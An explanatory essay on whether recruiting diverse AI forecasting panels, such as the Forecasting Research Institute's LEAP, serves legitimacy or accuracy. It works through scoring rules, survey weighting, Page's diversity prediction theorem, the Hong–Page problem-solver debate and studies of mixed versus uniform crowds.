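# Legitimacy and accuracy as reasons for diverse AI forecasting panels

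## AI forecasting panels and the two reasons for making them diverse

A forecasting panel is a group of people chosen to give numerical forecasts on the same questions. Panels on artificial intelligence answer questions such as how well a model will score on a mathematics test by a given date, or what share of a country's electricity AI systems will use. An organiser combines the members' answers into one figure and, where the question allows it, later checks that figure against what happened. Nobody has a reliable theory of how fast AI will advance, and specialists disagree widely, so a policymaker who wants a number usually consults a group.

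People often advise organisers of AI forecasting panels to recruit more widely across disciplines, countries, political camps or outlooks on the technology. They give two reasons, legitimacy and accuracy. The legitimacy argument is that policymakers and publics will accept, or ought to accept, forecasts from a panel that includes more than one position in the debate. The accuracy argument is that a mixed panel will make smaller errors. Wider recruitment can serve both aims, which is probably why people so often mention them together. But they are separate claims, and a finding that settles one may have no bearing on the other.

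The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) illustrates both reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched it in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a survey of five or six questions that goes out about once a month, for at least three years, to AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public.

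### From individual answers to a scored forecast

Panel members give a probability for whether an event will happen, and quantiles for a quantity. A member's 25th percentile, for example, is the value that the member thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. When the institute asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median answers among LEAP's experts were 9% for the 25th percentile, 18% for the 50th and 28% for the 75th.

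The organiser then combines the answers into an aggregate forecast, usually by taking the mean or the median. If five members put the chance of some event at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%, the mean is 25% but the median is 10%. Anyone who credits a panel's composition for a good forecast therefore has to check that the combining rule does not explain the result. A panel's spread is how far apart its members' forecasts are. Analysts measure it by the variance, or by the range of the middle half, which in this example runs from 10% to 20%.

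Scored accuracy is how close forecasts came to known outcomes under a rule that the organiser fixed in advance. The most common rule for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 each time. A 2025 survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was 60%, and OpenAI did raise the rating, so the Brier score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. On a similar question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median forecast was 30% and OpenAI again raised the rating, which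 gives a score of 0.49.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The same two forecasts earn −0.51 and −1.20. The two rules give similar results for middling probabilities but diverge near 0% and 100%. Suppose an event happens after one member gave it 1% and another gave it zero. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and minus infinity, and the second member can't make up for an infinite loss with later successes.

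Under both rules, members get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a member believes the chance of an event is *q* but reports *p*, the member should expect a Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Murphy and colleagues score probabilities with the Brier score and quantiles with another proper scoring rule, which can penalize overshooting and undershooting differently. At the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point a forecast is above the outcome and 0.25 for each point below it. At the 75th percentile the weights swap, and at the median both are 0.5. If AI turned out to assist 30% of working hours, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile answers of 9%, 18% and 28% would receive penalties of 5.25, 6 and 1.5 points.

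Calibration is a narrower idea, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a member is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Its forecasts may still not be very informative, because a member that always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and tell a policymaker nothing specific about the case at hand.

### What a panel can be diverse in

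Demographic diversity means differences in members' gender, age, ethnicity or nationality. Disciplinary diversity means differences in training and occupation, and worldview diversity means differences in broad beliefs about technology, politics and risk. Nationality deserves some separate attention because people in different countries also work under different laws, read different news and deal with different companies.

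An argument for one of these kinds of diversity may not apply to the others. The accuracy argument depends on members making different mistakes. A man and a woman who trained in the same laboratory and read the same papers may well make the same mistakes, so a panel could reach perfect gender balance without any change in its errors. But a citizen who wonders whether a panel speaks for people like her may care a good deal about gender or country and not at all about whether members' forecasting errors are correlated. Someone who recommends "diversity" has to specify which kind before anyone can test the claim.

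LEAP offers some evidence that an expert's discipline is a poor guide to their outlook on AI. Its experts belong to four communities: computer science, industry, economics and policy. *Introducing LEAP* compares each pair of communities on every question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. It reports that 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. With roughly 70 to 120 people in each group, the comparisons could miss modest differences, but they don't support the popular picture of sceptical economists and excited engineers. Individual experts disagreed a great deal. On the question about working hours, a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more. Discipline explains little of this disagreement, so adding economists to a panel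 of computer scientists might not add a different view of AI.

Agreement between the communities doesn't guarantee that they are right, either. After the fourth wave, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was underestimating progress on a hard programming benchmark.

### How LEAP chose its members

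A panel's sampling frame is the list from which the organiser draws its members. Murphy and colleagues built theirs around prominent experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". For computer scientists, they took highly cited authors at several career stages and lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at two large machine-learning conferences. They found economists through citation counts in the economics of technology, an existing panel of prominent US economists, and attendance lists from conferences on AI. Industry invitees had contributed to leading models or held technical jobs at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy experts, they listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and randomly picked up to five researchers from each. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI,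 and twelve joined.

In one step aimed at diversity of worldview, the organisers asked each invited respondent to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This brought in 172 further invitees, who had to meet a citation threshold or qualify under one of the other headings. Requesting likely opponents is an easy precaution against the well-known tendency of people to refer their friends.

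Across the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, whom Good Judgment Inc. had selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. The institute reports the three groups separately, so readers can see whether people with standing in the field and people with a record of accurate forecasting differ.

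After the organisers widened their search, the list of experts held about 4,000 names, and fewer than one in ten joined the panel. The rate was lowest in industry, where 57 of 1,640 people joined, compared with 96 of 881 in policy. The number of experts completing a survey then fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first wave and the eighth, which closed in May 2026. A long-running panel can therefore drift unintentionally from the mix of people its founders recruited.

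The recruitment rule fits the legitimacy reason best, because the organisers didn't pick these experts for their forecasting records, and few can have had one. The payment scheme fits the accuracy reason, since experts receive a flat $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes awarded according to proper scoring rules. *Introducing LEAP* lists three principles for the panel: accountability, "the wisdom of well-chosen crowds" and decision relevance. It mentions diversity of perspectives under the second, so on that account diversity is meant to improve the forecasts. But the perspectives have to come from people at the top of their fields, the sort of condition one would add for an audience in government.

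### Checking the panel for a worldview

When only a small share of invitees say yes, the ones who do may be unusual. The organisers had a particular worry about effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and in which many people are concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Murphy and colleagues compared first-wave respondents with the people on their initial frame:

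| Trait | Initial frame | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as among those invited. The definition of a tie was deliberately loose and included anyone whose employer had received money linked to the movement and anyone working on AI safety or catastrophic risk. The 28% figure is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a count of committed members.

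The organisers corrected for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts respondents' weights one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until the weighted group roughly matches the frame on every trait. If ties to effective altruism were the only trait used, each respondent with such ties would have a weight of 0.5 and each of the others about 1.2. The headline results did not change, and for the typical question the weighted and unweighted medians were the same. The largest shifts among experts were 0.38 standard deviations downward and 0.28 upward, based on the standard deviation of the members' own forecasts on the question.

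This is decent evidence against the suspicion that a surplus of effective altruists was steering LEAP's aggregate forecasts, but the panel's makeup could still have skewed them in other ways. The reweighting adjusted for several traits at once. It reduced the influence of people with ties to the movement and increased that of staff at the leading labs, so the effects of the two shifts could have cancelled out. Reweighting also works only with the people who answered, so it can't add the views of an economist who deleted the invitation because she thinks AI forecasting is a waste of time. Murphy and colleagues concede that their chosen traits might not capture all the variation in opinion.

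A panel that matches its sampling frame perfectly still has any skew the frame has. LEAP's weighting targets put 60% of experts in North America, 23% in Europe, 14% in Asia and 3% elsewhere. The organisers weight the public sample by political party, among other traits, but party does not appear among the weighting traits for experts. They say openly that by "representative" they mean representative of the frame. That is the right target for a US official who wants to know what the usual advisers think, though someone in Lagos or Jakarta could reasonably ask for a different one.

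### The complaint that AI forecasters are too alike

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong version of the complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They criticize forecasts of human extinction caused by AI, and they limit their points about bias to that subject. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper.

Their argument starts with who becomes an AI researcher. One of the main motives is a belief that AI can change the world, which colleagues then reinforce daily. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally think it might be terribly harmful. Within the smaller AI safety community, they suggest, giving a high probability of doom has become a way of showing commitment. Specialist forecasters are selected differently. Their community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and people who already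 worry about extinction have more reason to take up forecasting, which can tilt the group's views even if no individual is biased.

If election forecasters all leaned towards incumbents, a few elections would be enough to reveal the bias. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, and little else happens that would change a reasonable person's estimate much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suspect that people largely keep the views they arrived with. They point to a 2022 tournament on existential risks, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another and few changed their minds. If most of the forecasters share the same bias, averaging their forecasts will not remove it.

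Forecasts can vary widely, as the same essay complains these do, and still all err in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If the right answer were 0.01%, both figures would be far too high, and so would any average of them. Critics mean this kind of shared error when they call forecasters too alike.

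Some errors that panel members share may have nothing to do with how they were recruited. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsure forecasters will choose the high end of their range because the penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens is infinite. If they are right, this would affect any panel, however diverse. Their argument looks overstated, though, because under a proper scoring rule a forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities that seem plausible, not the highest.

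The AI Digest survey shows how recruitment can produce a like-minded sample. Its organisers found most of their 421 forecasters through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. Epoch AI describes a group of mostly junior people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes like human extinction. LEAP's experts, recruited through citation lists and staff pages, look quite different. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a somewhat easier milestone, AI that beats most professionals at non-physical work. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The two questions are worded differently, but the gap of about twenty years suggests that the way a panel is recruited can strongly affect its outlook.

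The AI Digest group did well on much of what it forecast, which counts against the complaint. Its median forecast for the year's best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. It did worse on consequences outside the laboratory. It expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. A shared outlook hurts accuracy only where it is wrong, and we can't tell from one year of results how often that will be.

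### Two claims, and what would count against each

The accuracy claim is that, for a given set of questions and a given rule for combining answers, a panel with more of some named kind of diversity will produce an aggregate forecast that scores better for accuracy than a less diverse panel's. Evidence would count against this claim if mixed and narrow panels of equal size and equal individual skill forecast the same events, and the mixed panels scored no better over many resolved questions. It would also count against the claim if newcomers from outside the usual circles erred in the same direction as everyone else. A mixed panel might also win only because its new members were individually better forecasters, in which case the improvement would come from their skill rather than diversity.

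The legitimacy claim has two versions. The first concerns perceived legitimacy, which means that people accept a panel as a proper source of advice. It predicts that more people will accept a panel's advice if they are told the panel is diverse. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same forecast and changing only the description of the members. If acceptance did not change, the claim would fail for that audience, although legislators might react differently from voters. It would also fail if people trusted whichever panel produced the forecast they liked.

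Warranted legitimacy is the property of deserving acceptance, whether or not people give it. A survey can't refute a claim about warranted legitimacy, but a good argument that a narrow panel can have everything that makes advice worth accepting would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor supply part of such an argument. They argue that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. A varied membership does not provide that explanation. They also do not propose a more varied panel as the remedy for forecasts of extinction. If nobody has a sound basis for a number, consulting a wider range of people is not much of an improvement.

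Some facts about a panel affect its legitimacy but have little bearing on its accuracy. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 to create a panel of AI experts, from a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. A critic who already thinks the field is too close to effective altruism may hold the grant against the forecasts, since the foundation has long had ties to the movement, but the source of the money cannot change any forecaster's Brier score.

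The two claims are easier to tell apart when AI systems make the forecasts. In the summer of 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own forecasting benchmark. An official who wanted only accurate forecasts on questions of that kind could reasonably ask a model. But the official would not learn from the model's forecast what the country's leading economists and computer scientists expect, which is a large part of what the institute set up LEAP to find out.

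## How a new member changes a panel's error

The accuracy argument for a diverse forecasting panel is that members who differ in training or outlook make different errors, which cancel when the organiser averages the forecasts. A diverse panel's average should therefore be closer to the outcome than a uniform panel's.

Whether diverse members make different errors is an empirical question, and it depends on the kind of diversity. LEAP's four professional communities rarely gave different answers, so mixing them may do little to cancel errors. New members also need relevant knowledge. In *Making the Difference* (2007), Scott Page, a social scientist whose work underlies much of the case for diverse groups, imagines a car company that asks all its engineers which models will sell best. He expects them to do badly because they know little about consumer tastes, but he would trust them to predict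 which of two designs will last longer.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that different errors will cancel. If one member's date for a milestone is two years too early and another's is six years too early, their mean is four years too early, which is the average of their two errors, so nothing has cancelled. Errors cancel only when they fall on both sides of the truth, which Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University who studies group judgement, calls "bracketing". In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, he describes asking students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. Their guesses ranged from $20 to $2,000 and averaged $70, and the right answer was $69.

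### The diversity prediction theorem

Page's best-known argument about forecasts rests on an identity that takes a few lines to derive. Let *s* be one member's forecast, *c* the mean of all the forecasts and *t* the true value. The member's error splits into two parts:

*s* − *t* = (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*s* − *t*)² = (*s* − *c*)² + 2(*s* − *c*)(*c* − *t*) + (*c* − *t*)²

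Now average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because the members' distances above and below their own mean add up to zero. The average of (*s* − *c*)² is the variance of the forecasts. Rearranging what is left gives

squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − variance

Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Since the variance can't be negative, the squared error of the mean prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error. Page illustrates the theorem with seven experts' predictions of the first dozen picks in American football's 2005 NFL draft. The experts' squared errors ran from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3, and the variance of their predictions was 102.9. The squared error of their average prediction was the difference, 34.4, which was lower than the best expert's 75.

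Some of the gain comes from squaring the errors. The two members who were two and six years too early have squared errors of 4 and 36, which average 20, while their mean is four years too early and has a squared error of 16. The identity holds, with a variance of 4, but the members' errors have not cancelled at all. The mean has a lower squared error only because squaring gives the six-year miss so much weight.

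The Brier score is a squared error too, so the identity also covers probabilities. In the panel whose five members put the chance of an event at 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%, the forecasts have a variance of 0.078. If the event happens, the members' average Brier score is 0.641 and the score of their mean, 25%, is 0.563. If it doesn't happen, the two scores are 0.141 and 0.063. The gap equals the variance in both cases. Without the member who said 80%, the mean would have been about 11%, which scores 0.79 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Including that member therefore improves the panel's forecast if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't, even though the variance is the same either way.

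Page draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability". The two terms have equal weight in the equation, but an organiser can't raise one and hold the other fixed, because both are computed from the same forecasts. A member who is far from the rest of the panel adds to the variance. Unless the truth lies in that direction, the same member is also far from the truth and so adds to the average individual error. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with two forecasters and a true value of 0.5, in which the variance of their forecasts rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of their mean rises from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

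Romaniega also finds this mistake in a lecture by Page, who said that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. A crowd can be badly wrong however large its variance is, as long as its average individual error is much larger. Page is more careful in a passage that Romaniega quotes from his book *The Diversity Bonus*, about choosing three students for a forecasting team. Page writes that choosing the three most accurate students ignores diversity, but that choosing the three with the largest diversity "makes even less sense".

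Researchers who combine machine-learning models have arrived at similar advice. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove comparable identities for a wide range of scoring rules, including the logarithmic score. They conclude that modellers should manage a trade-off between diversity and other sources of error rather than try to maximise diversity.

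Real forecasts don't support the stronger reading either. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that economists' average forecasts tended to be worse when their individual forecasts varied more. In three guessing experiments, Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, found no significant correlation between the spread of the guesses and the error of their average. The theorem is arithmetic, so no data could contradict it, though Nobre and Fontanari describe their finding as disagreeing with it. Their results are evidence against treating a wide spread as a sign of an accurate average.

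### When a newcomer improves the mean

An organiser who is thinking of adding one person needs a more specific result. Suppose a panel of *n* members has a mean error of *b*, where *b* is above zero, so the panel's average is too high. A newcomer joins with an error of *e*. The new mean error is (*nb* + *e*)/(*n* + 1), and the mean is no worse than before exactly when this lies between −*b* and *b*. Multiplying through by *n* + 1 and subtracting *nb* gives the range for the newcomer's error:

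−(2*n* + 1)*b* ≤ *e* ≤ *b*

A newcomer can be much further off in one direction than in the other without making the panel's mean less accurate. If nine members are on average one year too late, a newcomer can be at most one year too late but up to 19 years too early, and one who is nine years too early makes the mean exactly right. So someone who forecasts worse than everyone else on the panel can still improve it by erring in the opposite direction.

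*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) tests a similar case by simulation, with three forecasters and a quantity centred on zero. Two forecasters were too low, at −1 and −0.5. The researchers moved the third from −1 up to 3 and measured how much each forecaster contributed to the accuracy of the combined forecast. While all three were too low, the least biased contributed most. When the third became slightly too high, it contributed most. Once the third reached 2, the forecaster at −1 contributed most, because it did the most to offset the third's large error.

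A forecaster's value to a panel therefore depends on the other members, and a good individual record isn't enough to establish that value. *modelimportance* (2026), which presents software for measuring such contributions, makes the same point about models that do well on their own. In slides from 2021, Page cites a related result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Maithra Raghu, who showed that for some kinds of team task, no test of individuals can identify a nearly optimal team.

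### Nine forecasters and a tenth

Suppose nine members forecast the year in which AI will reach some milestone. They answer 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2034 and 2035, which gives a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of two years. The organiser then recruits a tenth member from outside the usual circles, who answers 2052. The mean moves to 2034. The newcomer has made the mean more accurate only if the milestone arrives later than 2033, which is halfway between the old mean and the new one.

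The table works out the terms of Page's identity for two possible outcomes, in squared years.

| | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 2036, nine members | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Truth 2036, ten members | 43.6 | 39.6 | 4 |
| Truth 2031, nine members | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Truth 2031, ten members | 48.6 | 39.6 | 9 |

If the milestone arrives in 2036, the tenth member is 16 years off, while no other member is off by more than seven. Yet adding the tenth member reduces the mean's error from four years to two. If the milestone arrives in 2031, the mean's error grows from one year to three. In both cases, the newcomer raises the variance by the same amount and also raises the average individual error. Which of the two rises more depends on when the milestone arrives.

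The newcomer barely changes the median. With nine members it is 2032, the fifth answer in order. With ten it is 2032.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, and it would be the same if the newcomer had said 2033 or 2152. Reporting the median therefore loses most of the gain from the newcomer if the truth is 2036 and avoids most of the damage if it is 2031. Three newcomers who all said 2052 would raise the mean to 2037 but the median only to 2033.5. LEAP's headline figures are medians, so recruiting a few people with unusual views would probably change them very little, whether those people were right or wrong.

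Using the newcomer rule to recruit for a single question is circular. To know that someone who says 2052 will help, the organiser has to think the milestone will probably come later than 2033. But an organiser who already thinks so has a reason to distrust the nine members' average, whether or not a tenth joins. The accuracy argument works better across many questions, where the organiser may not know which way the panel is wrong on any one of them but has some idea of how often newcomers are wrong in the same direction as the panel.

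The same algebra covers that case. Suppose that over many questions a newcomer's typical error is *r* times the typical error of the panel's mean, using the root of the average squared error for both. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two sets of errors, measured from zero so that a common bias counts as correlation. Adding the newcomer leaves the average squared error no worse when

*r*² + 2*nρr* ≤ 2*n* + 1

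For a panel of nine, *r* can be as high as 4.4 if the newcomer's errors are unrelated to the panel's. The limit drops to about 1.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.1 at 0.9. So a newcomer with independent errors can be a much worse forecaster than the panel and still be worth adding, but one who mostly repeats the panel's mistakes has to be nearly as accurate as the panel's average forecast. That is a demanding standard, because the average forecast is usually more accurate than most of the members.

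### Errors that members share

In another set of lecture slides, Page gives a formula that makes clear why averaging can't remove shared error. The expected squared error of a mean is

*B*² + Var/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Cov

Here *B* is the members' average bias, meaning how far they miss in the same direction over the long run. Var is the average variance of their errors around their own biases, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of members, which is positive when they tend to miss high together and low together. As the panel grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, the bias does not change, and the covariance term gets slightly larger.

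An invented example shows how quickly the benefit of adding similar members shrinks. Suppose every member has a bias of three years and a random error with a standard deviation of four years, and any two members' random errors have a correlation of 0.5. A panel of one has an expected squared error of 25, a panel of ten has 17.8 and a panel of a hundred has 17.1. Adding more members of the same kind can never bring the error below 17.

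Suppose the organiser keeps the panel at ten but replaces five members with people from a second group, whose random errors are as large as the first group's but unrelated to them. If the second group has the same three-year bias, the expected squared error falls to 13.8. If its bias is one year in the opposite direction, the expected squared error falls to 5.8. In this example, replacing half of a small panel reduces the error far more than making the panel ten times larger. This is the best case for using diversity to improve accuracy, and it requires a second group that is about as skilled as the first and makes different mistakes.

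Each extra member reduces a panel's error by less than the one before, even without shared error. In Soll's bottle exercise, a single student was off by $45 on average, the mean of two students' estimates by $35 and the mean of three by $30. Going from one person to two reduced the error as much as going from ten to fifty. A larger panel can also do worse if the added members are less skilled. Soll and two colleagues found this in a long-running survey of US economic forecasters, where the average of the ten people with the best recent records beat the average of everyone.

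Forecasts of COVID-19 show how much shared error can limit the benefit of combining models. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from many research groups' models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports errors on a scale where a simple baseline scores 1. The median model scored 0.87, the best single model 0.67 and the combined forecast 0.66. According to the paper, the combined forecast did little better than the best model because the models' errors were highly correlated. Still, it was much better than a typical model, which matters to anyone who can't tell in advance which model will be best.

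AI forecasters can easily make the same errors because they look at the same benchmark results and read the same announcements from a handful of companies. A panel drawn from ten countries, or one with equal numbers of economists and engineers, could still rely on all the same sources.

### Hong and Page's problem solvers

Lu Hong and Scott Page made another famous argument for diversity, one that doesn't depend on averaging, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They claimed that a team picked at random from a diverse population of intelligent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals from the same population. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". Grim, Singer and colleagues note in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* that a brief to the US Supreme Court cited the work in support of diversity in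 the armed forces.

The main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim and colleagues rebuilt. In it, problem solvers search for a high value on a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 12, 4 and 5. This solver checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then tries 4, then 5, then 12 again, until none of the three finds an improvement. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck. Over 1,000 runs, groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for groups of the nine best individuals, and the random group did better in 97.6% of runs.

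The best individuals do worse as a group than a random group does because they are so alike. On one of the loops, all nine of them had both 4 and 12 among their step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. A random group has more step sizes to try.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. Page gives four conditions for it. The problem must be hard enough that no individual always solves it, and every solver must have some competence. Whenever the group's answer is not the best one, someone in the population must be able to improve on it. The teams must also be fairly large and come from a big pool.

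*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 paper by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, criticises both Hong and Page's theorem and their simulation. Thompson first gives a counterexample in which two solutions have the same value and the whole group gets stuck. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argues that it then has almost no content. Suppose there are six solvers, and fifty throws of a die pick a random team, with repeats allowed. The team will almost certainly include all six. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the fifty best picks are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, and in Hong and Page's model fifty copies do no better than one. The random team does better because it contains everybody, including the best solver, but no employer or organiser of a forecasting panel chooses between teams like these.

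Thompson objects that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have known about for decades. She built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all of them did worse than the median random group.

Daniel Kuehn replied to her that a simple rule for breaking ties would deal with the counterexample. Romaniega correctly answers that such a rule only chooses between two equally good wrong answers and never gets the group to the right one. The theorem still holds if we assume that somebody can always make a strict improvement, but as Romaniega points out, that assumption makes it even more trivial.

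Grim and colleagues have a better reply on the simulation, arguing that random groups win because their members use more of the possible step sizes. When they built groups that repeated step sizes as little as possible, those groups beat random ones at every setting they tried. This seems to contradict Thompson's result because the two tests used different measures. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A group can therefore get a perfect score on that measure even if its members share many step sizes.

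The same researchers found that whether the slogan holds depends heavily on the type of problem. On a random loop, a solver's score is mostly luck, and the correlation between its scores on two such loops is only 0.16. When neighbouring points have similar values, the correlation quickly rises above 0.9, and it starts to make sense to call the top scorers experts. On most of these smoother loops, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, though by small margins. Random groups do better again if the solvers have a larger range of step sizes to draw on. When all the members search at the same time and then continue from the best point any of them has found, the best groups are mixed, with three or four top performers among the nine members.

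*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that the models can't provide reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Conor Mayo-Wilson's more modest lesson, from his comments on this debate, still holds: it isn't a conceptual truth that the best team consists of the best individuals.

### From problem solving to averaged forecasts

Hong and Page's theorem doesn't support even that lesson for forecasting. Their problem solvers can all recognise a better answer when they reach one and never move to a worse one, so a useless member does the group no harm. Forecasters can't check whether 2032 or 2052 is the better answer until the years have passed, and in a mean of ten forecasts a bad one has a tenth of the weight. In Romaniega's rival theorem, a single member of the diverse group makes a single solution worse. The group can then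 get stuck in a disagreement, and the more able group does better. Romaniega's assumptions are as convenient for his conclusion as Hong and Page's were for theirs, but it is fair to say that any forecaster sometimes makes things worse.

The two mechanisms may favour different tasks. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, and ability mattered more when they solved hard technical problems. This is encouraging for forecasting panels, whose members mostly estimate quantities. The pattern is roughly the opposite of what Hong and Page's mechanism would produce, which suggests that any benefit to a panel's forecasts comes from errors that cancel in the average.

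Hong and Page's model better fits the work done before the forecast. One member of an AI panel might notice that a shortage of electrical transformers will delay new data centres, and the others could recognise this as important and revise their dates. A varied group is probably more likely to include someone who knows about transformers. But members who fill in a survey separately never hear the point, and those who do discuss it may not change their forecasts, as happened in the 2022 tournament on existential risks.

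## Whether diverse panels have forecast better

Psychologists have come fairly close to testing the accuracy argument directly, by comparing small mixed and uniform crowds of ordinary people on subjects such as football scores and elections. The evidence on AI forecasts is less direct, because it comes mostly from records of how well different groups of forecasters did, and we have to infer how a mixed group would have done.

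### Demographic diversity in small crowds

The psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett tested the demographic version of the claim in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018). Using simulations and surveys, they found that a small, socially mixed crowd can beat a uniform one only if three conditions all hold. Social identity must predict people's answers, its effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average answers must fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is Soll's bracketing applied to groups instead of individuals.

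An invented example shows why all three matter. Suppose two groups of fans guess how many points a football team will score, and guesses within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. If one group's average is a point too high and the other's is a point too low, a crowd of eight from a single group has a typical error of 3.7 points and a crowd with four from each has a typical error of 3.5, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If the averages are 2.5 points too high and 2.5 too low, the typical errors are 4.3 and 3.5, which is a worthwhile gain. But if the averages are 7.5 and 12.5 points too high, the single-group crowds have typical errors of 8.3 and 13.0 points, and the mixed crowd has a typical error of 10.6, about what an organiser would get on average by picking one of the two groups at random.

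In seven survey studies, de Oliveira Chen and Nisbett found that real judgments rarely met the three conditions. They also compared diverse crowds with homogeneous ones, making each crowd by averaging the answers of eight randomly selected people. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), the nine judgment tasks included predicting the points in a rivalry football game, the votes for presidential candidates and the ratings of two dozen books. The diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a small margin. De Oliveira Chen's explanation was that "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike". People within one social group disagree a great deal, so a homogeneous crowd gets most of the benefit of averaging.

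Most people expect a bigger effect. For a poster called *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, the same two researchers asked participants which kind of crowd would be more accurate. For a political question, 58% chose the diverse crowd, compared with 56% for a sports question and 84% for a question about attendance at a festival concert. No more than 18% correctly answered that the two kinds would do about equally well.

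Participants also guessed how each social group had answered, and they exaggerated the differences between groups. De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett averaged these guesses as if they were real answers. Even then, diverse crowds of 36 did no better than homogeneous ones on politics or sports. Diverse crowds did better only on the concert question, where crowds of 16 had about a quarter less error. So even someone who believes that liberals and conservatives see an election very differently may have little reason to expect a gain from mixing them, because the two sides also have to be wrong in opposite directions.

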